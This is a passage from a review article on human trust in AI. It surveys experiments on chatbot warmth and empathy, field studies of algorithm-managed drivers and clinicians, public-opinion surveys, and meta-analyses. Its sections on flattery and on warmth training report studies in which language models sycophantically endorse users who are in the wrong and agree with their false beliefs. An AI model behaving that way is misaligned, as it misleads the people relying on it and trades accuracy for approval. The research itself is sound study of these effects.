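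A meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) found that human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect overall on people's responses to robots, but no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The effect varied with the robot's purpose and was most consistent in social settings. An earlier meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that a robot's performance was the factor most closely associated with trust. The ratings participants gave in Salem and colleagues' study fit that result, but their compliance does not.

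Companies now hope to sell humanoid robots for the home, where appearance, physical presence and reliability will all matter. Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025) asked 76 people about such robots in two questionnaire studies, using images of imaginary humanoids and special-purpose machines doing household and care tasks. Pictures make it practical to study products that few people own, but they leave out physical presence, which in earlier experiments made people more willing to do what a robot asked.

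## Experiments on warmth and empathy in chatbots

Researchers once had to build a robot or animate a character to study how a machine's social behaviour affects trust. Now they can change a language model's behaviour by writing a few sentences of instructions. The same model can discuss the same subject in a friendly or brusque way, with no face or body to complicate the comparison. Researchers can also retrain a model on friendlier text or adjust its internal calculations. But any of these methods may change more than the researcher intended, for example by making the model less accurate as well as friendlier.

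### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used written instructions to vary the behaviour of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

For 58 people, the instructions set the chatbot's warmth (such as friendliness and kindness) and competence (such as skill and confidence) each at one of three levels. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Each person tried all nine combinations and rated them from 1 to 7. The table shows how much average ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality.

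| Quality | Trust | Human likeness | Closeness to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No clear effect | +0.41 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 | +0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | +0.49 | +0.27 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The instructions raised ratings of competence by 2.97 points and ratings of warmth by 2.83, so the difference in trust was not due to a larger change in competence. Warmth may have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent, since making it warmer also raised its competence ratings by 0.40 points. If each point of perceived competence adds about three-quarters of a point of trust, as the results for competence suggest, that rise would explain half of warmth's effect on trust.

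Most of the gain in trust came between the lowest and middle levels of warmth, and there was no detectable gain from middle to high. A company whose chatbot is already fairly friendly is therefore unlikely to gain much trust by making it effusive.

The finding on empathy is less certain. Instructing the chatbot to show cognitive empathy raised ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, less than instructing it to share people's feelings did (0.46). The cognitive empathy instruction raised ratings of competence by 0.80, so people may have trusted the chatbot more because its answers seemed more capable, not because they felt understood.

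Kadambi and colleagues measured trust with one question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", so researchers cannot separate cognitive from emotional trust in the answers. The results also don't show whether people were right to trust the more competent versions. The instructions defined competence partly as confidence, so a confident tone may have raised trust whether or not the AI's responses were better.

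### Flattery

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them excessively or flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

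The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For two of the experiments, the table compares people who got a flattering reply with those who got a critical one.

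| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the source of the flattering reply, even though the reply contradicted what most of the forum's readers thought. If those readers were right, people put more trust in the source that gave worse advice. This is less clear for the real conflicts, because nobody else had judged them and some people may have deserved support.

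The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may also come from people losing trust in a chatbot that criticised them. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support.

According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work, the questions about morals covered qualities including whether the AI was truthful, considerate and genuine, while those about ability covered whether it was capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. The moral qualities are closer to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity than to comfort or closeness. Agreeing with someone shows none of the qualities on either list, but it raised both scores by similar amounts. People also described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one.

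Cheng and colleagues tested friendliness separately from agreement by writing some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral one. The style did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. It affected only trust in the AI's morals, which flattery raised less when the reply was also friendly. This suggests that a chatbot could kindly tell someone they were in the wrong without losing much trust, though the evidence for the effect on moral trust is weak.

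In another version of the experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human. These people trusted the reply more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups about equally. A "written by AI" label may therefore lower trust without making people harder to mislead.

### Training a model to be warmer

If tone and agreement have separate effects, developers could in principle make a chatbot friendly without making it flattering. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this may take deliberate effort. They had a language model rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual and medical questions.

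The original models had error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average.) The difference was larger when the user's message contained more than a question:

| User's message | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
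|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Someone who says he feels low and thinks the Earth is flat, for example, might get both sympathy and agreement.

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the increase in errors. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

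Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off from people, who often soften the truth or tell white lies to be kind. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm will produce this trade-off. The models they used were already old when the paper appeared, and large companies may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem.

Their experiments tested models without measuring users' trust, while Kadambi and colleagues measured trust without reporting how accurate the answers were. To see how the two effects might combine, suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and people accept 80 per cent of its answers at random, so they accept 16 wrong ones. Warmth training then raises the number of errors to 27 and the share of answers people accept to 85 per cent, so they accept about 23 wrong ones. Lower accuracy accounts for most of that increase, between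 five and six wrong answers, and higher trust accounts for little more than one. With these figures, keeping a warm chatbot accurate would matter more than making its users wary.

### First-person speech and stated values

Human-like language does not always make people rely more on an AI. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people agreed with the system less often when it expressed doubt in the first person. A chatbot that says "I" usually differs from an impersonal one in other ways too, such as being friendlier or claiming to have feelings. Experiments that change all of these together cannot isolate the effect of the pronoun.

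In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) changed only how they described the AI. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, with an AI that suggested the next few words. One group first saw a chart of the AI's values, including how important family, work and religion were "in its life". The AI's suggestions made up 23.8 per cent of this group's final text, compared with 36.4 per cent among people who saw no chart.

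Two other groups answered questions about their own values before seeing the AI's answers, and one of these groups saw both sets side by side. These groups did not rely on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart. Even the result for the first group is less certain than it appears, because the researchers' test seems to have counted each person's two texts as if different people had written them.

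The chart made the AI seem to have opinions, as a person does, but it also showed people that those opinions might differ from theirs. The second effect is the more likely reason people relied on the AI less, because among those who saw its values, people whose own values differed more from them used fewer of its suggestions. The suggestions were mostly neutral on those values, so people seem to have reacted more to the chart than to anything the AI wrote. It is hard to say whether they were right to do so, since there is no correct way to describe a favourite food.

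### Month-long trials

People may react differently to a chatbot they use every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

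Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those whose chatbot spoke in a neutral or engaging voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who used text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on it, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages disappeared among heavy users.

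The comparison may make the voices look better than they are, because holding time equal leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text, and heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

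People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Either could cause the other, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied warmth more precisely. They found a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that made it act as if it wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have its own experiences and showing interest in the user. They could add or subtract this pattern at a chosen strength. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

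The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Helpfulness is close to cognitive trust, and feeling understood is closer to emotional trust. The results therefore fit Glikson and Woolley's view that human likeness mainly affects people's feelings. But Kadambi and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot also seemed more useful. Their participants tried nine versions in a row and could compare them, whereas each person in the longer trial used only one.

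The warmer versions lost some of their appeal over time. They were 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the colder ones more engaging. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew. A single-session study would have overestimated how much people like a warm chatbot and underestimated how attached they become to it. Most ratings were highest for a moderately warm version and lower for the warmest.

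The trial also helps explain Komiak and Benbasat's finding that shoppers trusted an agent more when it seemed personalised. Kirk and colleagues let some versions of their model remember earlier conversations. People clearly noticed, but the memory made little difference to how much they liked the model or how helpful they found it. Relationship-seeking models also seemed more personalised, even without memory of the user, so friendliness alone can make a system seem personalised.

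### When support is the purpose

The main concern about warmth is that it can make people trust a chatbot more without making it more accurate, and can even make it less accurate. The reply is that someone whose father has just died, for example, may want comfort rather than information, and a chatbot that comforts her has done what she needed. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which chatbot users reported better moods, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts.

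Their own trial gives this reply limited support. People felt slightly better after talking to the warmer versions than to the colder ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on their loneliness and social contact. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But most participants had not sought help, and the chatbot was a general one, not one trained for counselling. The effects could also be larger than the average for people who are isolated or bereaved.

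Observational evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and a follow-up survey of 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. However, nearly two-thirds of the users did not take part in the follow-up. People whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may also have kept using their companions, which could partly explain the result.

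Accuracy matters even when people turn to a chatbot for comfort, because they mix requests for comfort with factual questions. A woman who has lost her father may go on to ask whether she can take sleeping tablets with her other medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer reduced their accuracy more when users expressed sadness. They suggest training models on examples of kind disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but have not shown that this would keep a model both warm and accurate.

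### Explanations, reliability and emotional trust

These experiments provide much more evidence about warmth than about how explanations or reliability affect people's feelings. None of them varied whether users got an explanation, or how often the chatbot failed, and then measured emotional trust separately. Kadambi and colleagues came nearest to this when they found that a more competent chatbot made people feel 0.41 points closer to it. This small effect suggests that people can become attached to a system partly because it is useful.

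In the experiment on imaginary court cases, explanations raised emotional trust in a court's decision process, not in a chatbot. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may respond differently. It is also unclear whether emotional trust in a chatbot lasts after the chatbot makes mistakes, as McAllister expected it to between colleagues. Researchers could test this by having people use a warm or a neutral chatbot for a month, then making both equally unreliable and measuring whether comfort with the chatbot falls as quickly as confidence in its answers.

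## Field studies and surveys of people who use AI

In most experiments, participants had little to lose, could ignore the advice, and had no reason to think the system served someone else's interests. Outside the laboratory, a driver's income may depend on an algorithm, and a doctor may be held responsible for a diagnosis. Field researchers observe or interview such people, usually in small numbers, while surveys reach thousands but record only what people say.

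### Drivers who work under an algorithm

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 21 drivers for the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft in 13 American cities. The study also drew on interviews with 12 passengers and 128 posts from drivers' online forums. An algorithm offered passengers to drivers, who had about 15 seconds to accept each one. The companies tracked how many offers drivers accepted, and could remove drivers who refused too many or got low ratings from passengers.

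These drivers' high acceptance rates reveal little about how much they trust the algorithm, although many experiments use agreement rate to measure trust. One driver said he had accepted a ride because his acceptance rate had to be high and there was "lots of pressure" to keep it there. A driver who accepts 95 offers out of 100 under such pressure might accept only 60 if she could refuse without penalty.

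Drivers still had some choice, and whether they accepted a request depended partly on whether it made sense to them. The companies told them that requests went to the closest driver, but other factors also counted, such as ratings and time spent logged in. One driver got a request from more than ten minutes away, saw on the map that three other drivers were close to the passenger, assumed the system had made a mistake and refused. The driver who mentioned the pressure had sometimes gone 17 miles to pick someone up because he could tell that he was the closest.

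Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining each assignment could make drivers more willing to accept unattractive ones. That is plausible, but the drivers had worked out the reasons for assignments themselves, so the interviews can't show how they would react to an explanation from the company.

Knowing more about the algorithm also helped drivers avoid its assignments. One Lyft driver knew that the app searched a wider area the longer he waited for a passenger, so he switched it off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who didn't know this either refused such requests, which lowered their acceptance rate, or accepted rides that weren't worth the drive. In a typical experiment, the designer and the user both want the user to make the right decision, but here an explanation could help the driver and hurt the company. Lee and colleagues point out that companies may prefer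 drivers to know less so that they can't game the system.

The app also coloured the parts of the map where high demand had raised fares. More than half of the drivers did not let this influence them. Fares sometimes changed by the second, and some drivers arrived to find that the higher fare had gone. A couple of drivers trusted their own knowledge more than the map, including one who had lived in the city for 35 years. Their distrust may have been well calibrated, because a map can show correctly where fares are high now and still be a poor predictor of where a driver will earn most in ten minutes. But they had no good way to check, since the companies did not explain how they calculated the areas.

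The drivers interviewed expressed mixed feelings more than general distrust. Most were satisfied with how much control they had over their assignments. One who also drove a taxi preferred the taxi firm's system, which showed him every request and let him choose. Nineteen of the 21 drove part-time, so people who depended on the work for a living may have felt differently.

*Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) also uses interviews and forum posts, and describes Uber drivers guessing, resisting, switching and gaming the system. Mohlmann and Zalmanson interpret this behaviour as an attempt to regain autonomy, though writers on trust often cite it as a sign of distrust. A driver who games the system does not necessarily distrust it, just as an employee may want more freedom from a manager she considers competent and fair.

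Much of the drivers' conflict was about the company rather than the quality of its software. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) found tensions over how drivers did their work, what they earned and whether they belonged to the organisation. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers, found that the company promoted them as independent entrepreneurs while exerting considerable indirect control over them.

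### Whose interests the system serves

Users of a free service may not realise that there is an algorithm to trust or distrust. Eslami and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Many of the 25 were surprised and angry when they found out. Some had noticed that friends' posts were missing and assumed that the friends had decided to exclude them.

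The researchers showed people which posts the algorithm had left out of their Facebook feeds. The first reaction was negative, but by the end of the study most people were satisfied with their feeds. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before they knew about the algorithm. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Had the researchers recorded only the first reaction, they might have concluded that transparency does lasting damage.

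However, people can be satisfied with a feed without trusting it. Someone who distrusts Facebook may stay because her friends are there, and may be content with the posts she sees without believing the company chose them for her benefit.

In a field study by Alan and colleagues (2014), households that tried an energy adviser asked whose interests it served. The question was sensible, because an adviser paid by suppliers could quote every price correctly and still leave out the cheapest supplier. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, households could trust such an adviser's ability but not its benevolence. Participants in experiments rarely need to ask this question, since the researcher who built the adviser has nothing to sell them.

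People also worry about what a provider will do with their data. In Deloitte's *Europeans are optimistic about generative AI*, 66 per cent of European users named confidentiality and security as a priority for building trust, compared with 59 per cent for a record of accuracy and 57 per cent for understanding the AI's decisions. The priorities people state may not be the ones that change their behaviour, but researchers who vary only accuracy and explanations leave out the one these users named most often.

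### Clinicians and their colleagues

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at a large American hospital, whereas experiments with clinicians have mostly used written cases. Three departments at the hospital used AI tools to detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

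The lung cancer specialists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to what they already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. A survey asking which departments used AI would have missed this difference, because it would have counted all three.

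The study suggests that a department's working habits affect whether its members can use advice given without reasons. It can't show how much those habits mattered, because the departments also used different tools and had different diagnoses to make.

Henry and colleagues (2022) interviewed doctors and nurses about a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians' trust came from using the system, from experts' endorsements and from being free to overrule it. They did not need a deep understanding of machine learning to trust it.

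A colleague's endorsement can make people's trust in an AI system more accurate or less so. A senior doctor who has followed the system's warnings for a year knows more about its reliability than a new nurse does. But if the doctor is instead relying on the opinion of a colleague who heard good things at a conference, a whole ward may trust a system that none of its members has checked. Participants in online experiments work alone, so researchers can't use these experiments to observe how colleagues' endorsements affect trust.

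A larger study in Kenya measured whether AI improved clinicians' decisions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a language-model tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors found that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without the tool.

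The researchers say these results required a design that fitted into clinicians' work and active efforts to encourage them to use the tool. The encouragement seems justified here because errors fell. A rise in trust or use alone would not have been enough to justify it.

### Why one questionnaire cannot show what causes trust

Researchers often analyze surveys of trust with a path model, a diagram in which numbered arrows show how strongly people's ratings are connected. *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) used this approach to study AI services. Causability is how well an explanation helps a person understand what caused an output. In Shin's model, causability leads to perceived explainability, which leads to trust.

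The arrows come from the researcher's theory, and the data may fit other arrows just as well. Suppose users rate how explainable a system is, how much they trust it and how likely they are to keep using it. The correlation is 0.5 between explainability and trust, 0.4 between trust and intended use, and 0.2 between explainability and intended use. Three models make the same prediction about the last of these figures:

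| Model | Possible story | Predicted correlation between explainability and intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability → trust → use | Clear explanations earn trust, so people plan to keep using the system | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Use → trust → explainability | People who plan to keep using the system come to trust it, then find it clear | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Explainability ← trust → use | People who trust the system find it clear and plan to keep using it | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

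All three fit the data perfectly, so a good fit is no reason to prefer the first. A fourth possibility is that people who are in a good mood or like the product rate everything highly.

Finding an AI explainable is also different from getting an explanation. In Matschak and colleagues' experiment with used cars, people's ratings of the AI's competence were related to how transparent they found it, but not clearly to whether they had received an explanation. A survey would have captured only the first result.

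Surveying the same people again months later would let researchers see whether perceived explainability changed before trust did. But it would not rule out a third influence, such as a software update that improved both the explanations and the answers.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Each person rated the Chinese model DeepSeek and ChatGPT between February and April 2025. The researchers adapted McAllister's questions to measure cognitive and emotional trust separately. They also asked about trust in the government's handling of AI, including whether the officials responsible were trustworthy.

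The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5. "Low" and "high" trust in government mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, everyone | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Emotional trust, everyone | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.26 |
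| Emotional trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

On average, people trusted DeepSeek slightly more than the other model, mainly in emotional trust. This gap almost disappeared among people with little trust in the government. Each person rated both models, so a habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain the difference, which makes this stronger evidence than most surveys of trust.

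The explanation is less certain. Huang and colleagues argue that people transfer their trust in the state to the country's AI. But people who trust the government may also be more patriotic and prefer Chinese products of any kind, and the survey began only weeks after DeepSeek became famous around the world. Some people may also have agreed with one of the statements about emotional trust, that the model gives "empathetic and specific responses", because DeepSeek writes better Chinese.

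Huang and colleagues also suggest that people with high trust in the government see the limits on what Chinese models will discuss as protection rather than a fault. They asked participants about trust but not about their reactions to those limits, so this remains a conjecture. Because ChatGPT is officially unavailable in mainland China, their participants had made an effort to use foreign AI, and the preference for DeepSeek may be greater among people who haven't.

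The researchers describe the influence of trust in government as "profoundly stronger" on emotional than on cognitive trust, but the table supports a milder claim. DeepSeek's advantage grows by 0.34 points for emotional trust and 0.21 points for cognitive trust between low and high trust in government. Even judgements of competence seem to depend partly on what people think of the institutions around a system, which an experiment with an invented adviser could not have shown.

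### What large surveys ask about trust

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* brings together surveys from more than 30 countries. In most of these countries, a majority say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but people are becoming more nervous about AI. People in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

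The 2025 edition of a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66 per cent used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In 17 countries where the researchers had asked similar questions before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting of AI as they used it more.

Software developers show a similar pattern. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 84 per cent used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. But only 33 per cent said they trusted the accuracy of the tools' output, down from 43 per cent, and 46 per cent said they distrusted it. Visitors to the website chose whether to take part, so these figures may not represent all developers.

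Surveys of news audiences appear to contradict this. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers the United States, Argentina, Japan, Australia and five European countries. Simon (2026), one of its researchers, summarises the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Among people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75 per cent trusted the answers. The figure was 76 per cent for advice and 72 per cent for news.

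These percentages leave out people who avoid AI because they distrust it. They also concern answers people chose to ask for, whereas the KPMG survey asked about AI in general. Someone may trust a chatbot to convert ounces to grams but not trust "AI systems", a phrase that might bring to mind driverless cars or automated loan refusals.

Even surveys of similar people can produce very different results. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news, compared with 72 per cent in the other survey. Different countries or wording may explain the gap. Only 4 per cent regularly clicked through to the original sources, so apparently many users who don't trust AI-generated news still don't check it.

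Survey questions about design features are rarer. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) reports that nearly half of respondents preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI designed to imitate human conversation and empathy. The university presents this as a result about trust, but the question was about preference and made people choose between two qualities that a chatbot can have at once.

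### Trust in the companies behind AI

Some polls measure trust in the people who make AI. The Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which 1,088 people said whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each leader, from 65 per cent for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81 per cent for Palantir's Alex Karp.

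TechSpot reports that the participants were all between 18 and 34, so they do not represent the public as a whole. The question also was not about whether Microsoft's or Palantir's products work. Someone could think a product is excellent and still expect the company's head to put profit before safety.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a more representative survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Over that period, the share fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats. Neither change seems to be about the technology, since supporters of both parties can use the same chatbots. As in China, opinions of AI appear to depend partly on politics.

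Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year. It had been 40 per cent in 2023, so the rise looks more like a return to earlier views than a steady worsening of opinion.

### Rising use without rising trust

While confidence in companies stayed the same, the share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. The change in wording probably did not cause the increase, because the new question should, if anything, count fewer people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

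Pew has also asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park (2026) report the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The table shows these results alongside the share of adults who use ChatGPT.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
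| Use ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, then hardly changed while the use of ChatGPT more than doubled. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, to 55 per cent, although younger people use chatbots more than older people. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Americans also used AI more, while their views of it worsened and their trust stayed low.

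People can be concerned about AI and still trust it. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and a person might fear this because she thinks AI is competent. Questions about concern therefore measure trust less directly than Pew's question about companies or Stack Overflow's about accuracy.

Simon reports that 51 per cent of people in six countries now use AI every week. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) recorded a rise in weekly use in the same countries from 18 to 34 per cent over the previous year. Simon concludes that trust does not seem central to why people rely on AI. When asked why they use it, 64 per cent chose faster and easier answers, and 56 per cent chose being able to ask in ordinary language. Only 21 per cent said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

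This conclusion may go too far. People asked why they take a particular bus will probably say it's quick, and few will say they trust the driver not to crash, but they would stop taking it if they lost that trust. Similarly, people may need some trust in a chatbot to use it, even if convenience attracts them to it. The option about reliability was also demanding, because someone can trust AI's answers without thinking they are better than those from other sources.

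### Does trust cause use?

If trust has not risen, more people must be using AI for some other reason. Trust might still determine who uses it. For example, 100 people might each have a different level of trust in chatbots, from 1 to 100, and use one only if their trust is high enough to outweigh the trouble and risk. If chatbots then become cheaper and easier to use, people with less trust will start to find them worthwhile.

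| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest trust at which people use a chatbot | 68 | 52 |
| Number of users | 33 | 49 |
| Average trust, everyone | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Average trust, users only | 84 | 76 |

Use rises as much as it did in Pew's surveys, although nobody's trust has changed. Trust still fully determines who uses a chatbot, both before and after the increase. Average trust among users falls because the new users trust chatbots less than the existing users do, which could explain part of the decline in trust among developers in Stack Overflow's survey. A company that saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that its product had disappointed people.

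Several changes have made AI easier to use or harder to avoid. For example, search engines now put AI-generated answers above their results, and 57 per cent of people in the 2026 Reuters Institute survey had seen one in the past week. In a Pew survey, 10 per cent of Americans were not sure whether they had ever read one, so they can't be said to have decided to trust these answers.

Employers also affect use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily for professional purposes rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. Some of these users presumably had little choice, like the Uber drivers. Surveys that do not record whether use is voluntary will mix people who trust a system with people who only put up with it.

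Using AI also differs from relying on it. A developer who uses AI every day to write code may accept little on trust, because she can easily test the code and discard it if it fails. A patient who asks a chatbot once about a lump and decides not to see a doctor is far more vulnerable, even though a survey of how often people use AI would rank him below the developer.

Using AI may also increase people's trust in it as they gain experience. Or disappointed people may stop using it, so that the remaining users are the more satisfied ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a random half of a group free access to a good chatbot and track everyone's trust and use for a year, including people who gave up. They would also need to record which answers people accepted and whether those answers were right, because more trust and use would not alone show that anyone was better off.

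## What reviews and meta-analyses find when studies are pooled

Experiments and surveys on trust in AI often disagree. A meta-analysis combines them by converting each study's result to a common scale, such as a correlation, and averaging the results, with more weight given to the more precise ones. When the results differ by more than chance would produce, statisticians call this heterogeneity. If ten studies all find a correlation near 0.2, their average is a good guide to what the next study will find. If five find 0 and five find 0.4, the average is also 0.2, but it matches none of the results.

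### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it.

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for some 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The figure is easier to picture as a comparison between two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without. A correlation of *r* then corresponds to a gap between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, of:

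*d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)*

Here the gap is 0.40 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, there is a 61 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who was given explanations will report more trust than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. If explanations had no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average correlation. Atf and Lewis report that about 78 per cent of the variation between results is beyond what chance would produce. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation is between about 0.01 and 0.38 in most settings, which corresponds to a chance of between 51 and 72 per cent in the two-group comparison. A designer who adds explanations to a new product might therefore see anything from almost no change in trust to a large one.

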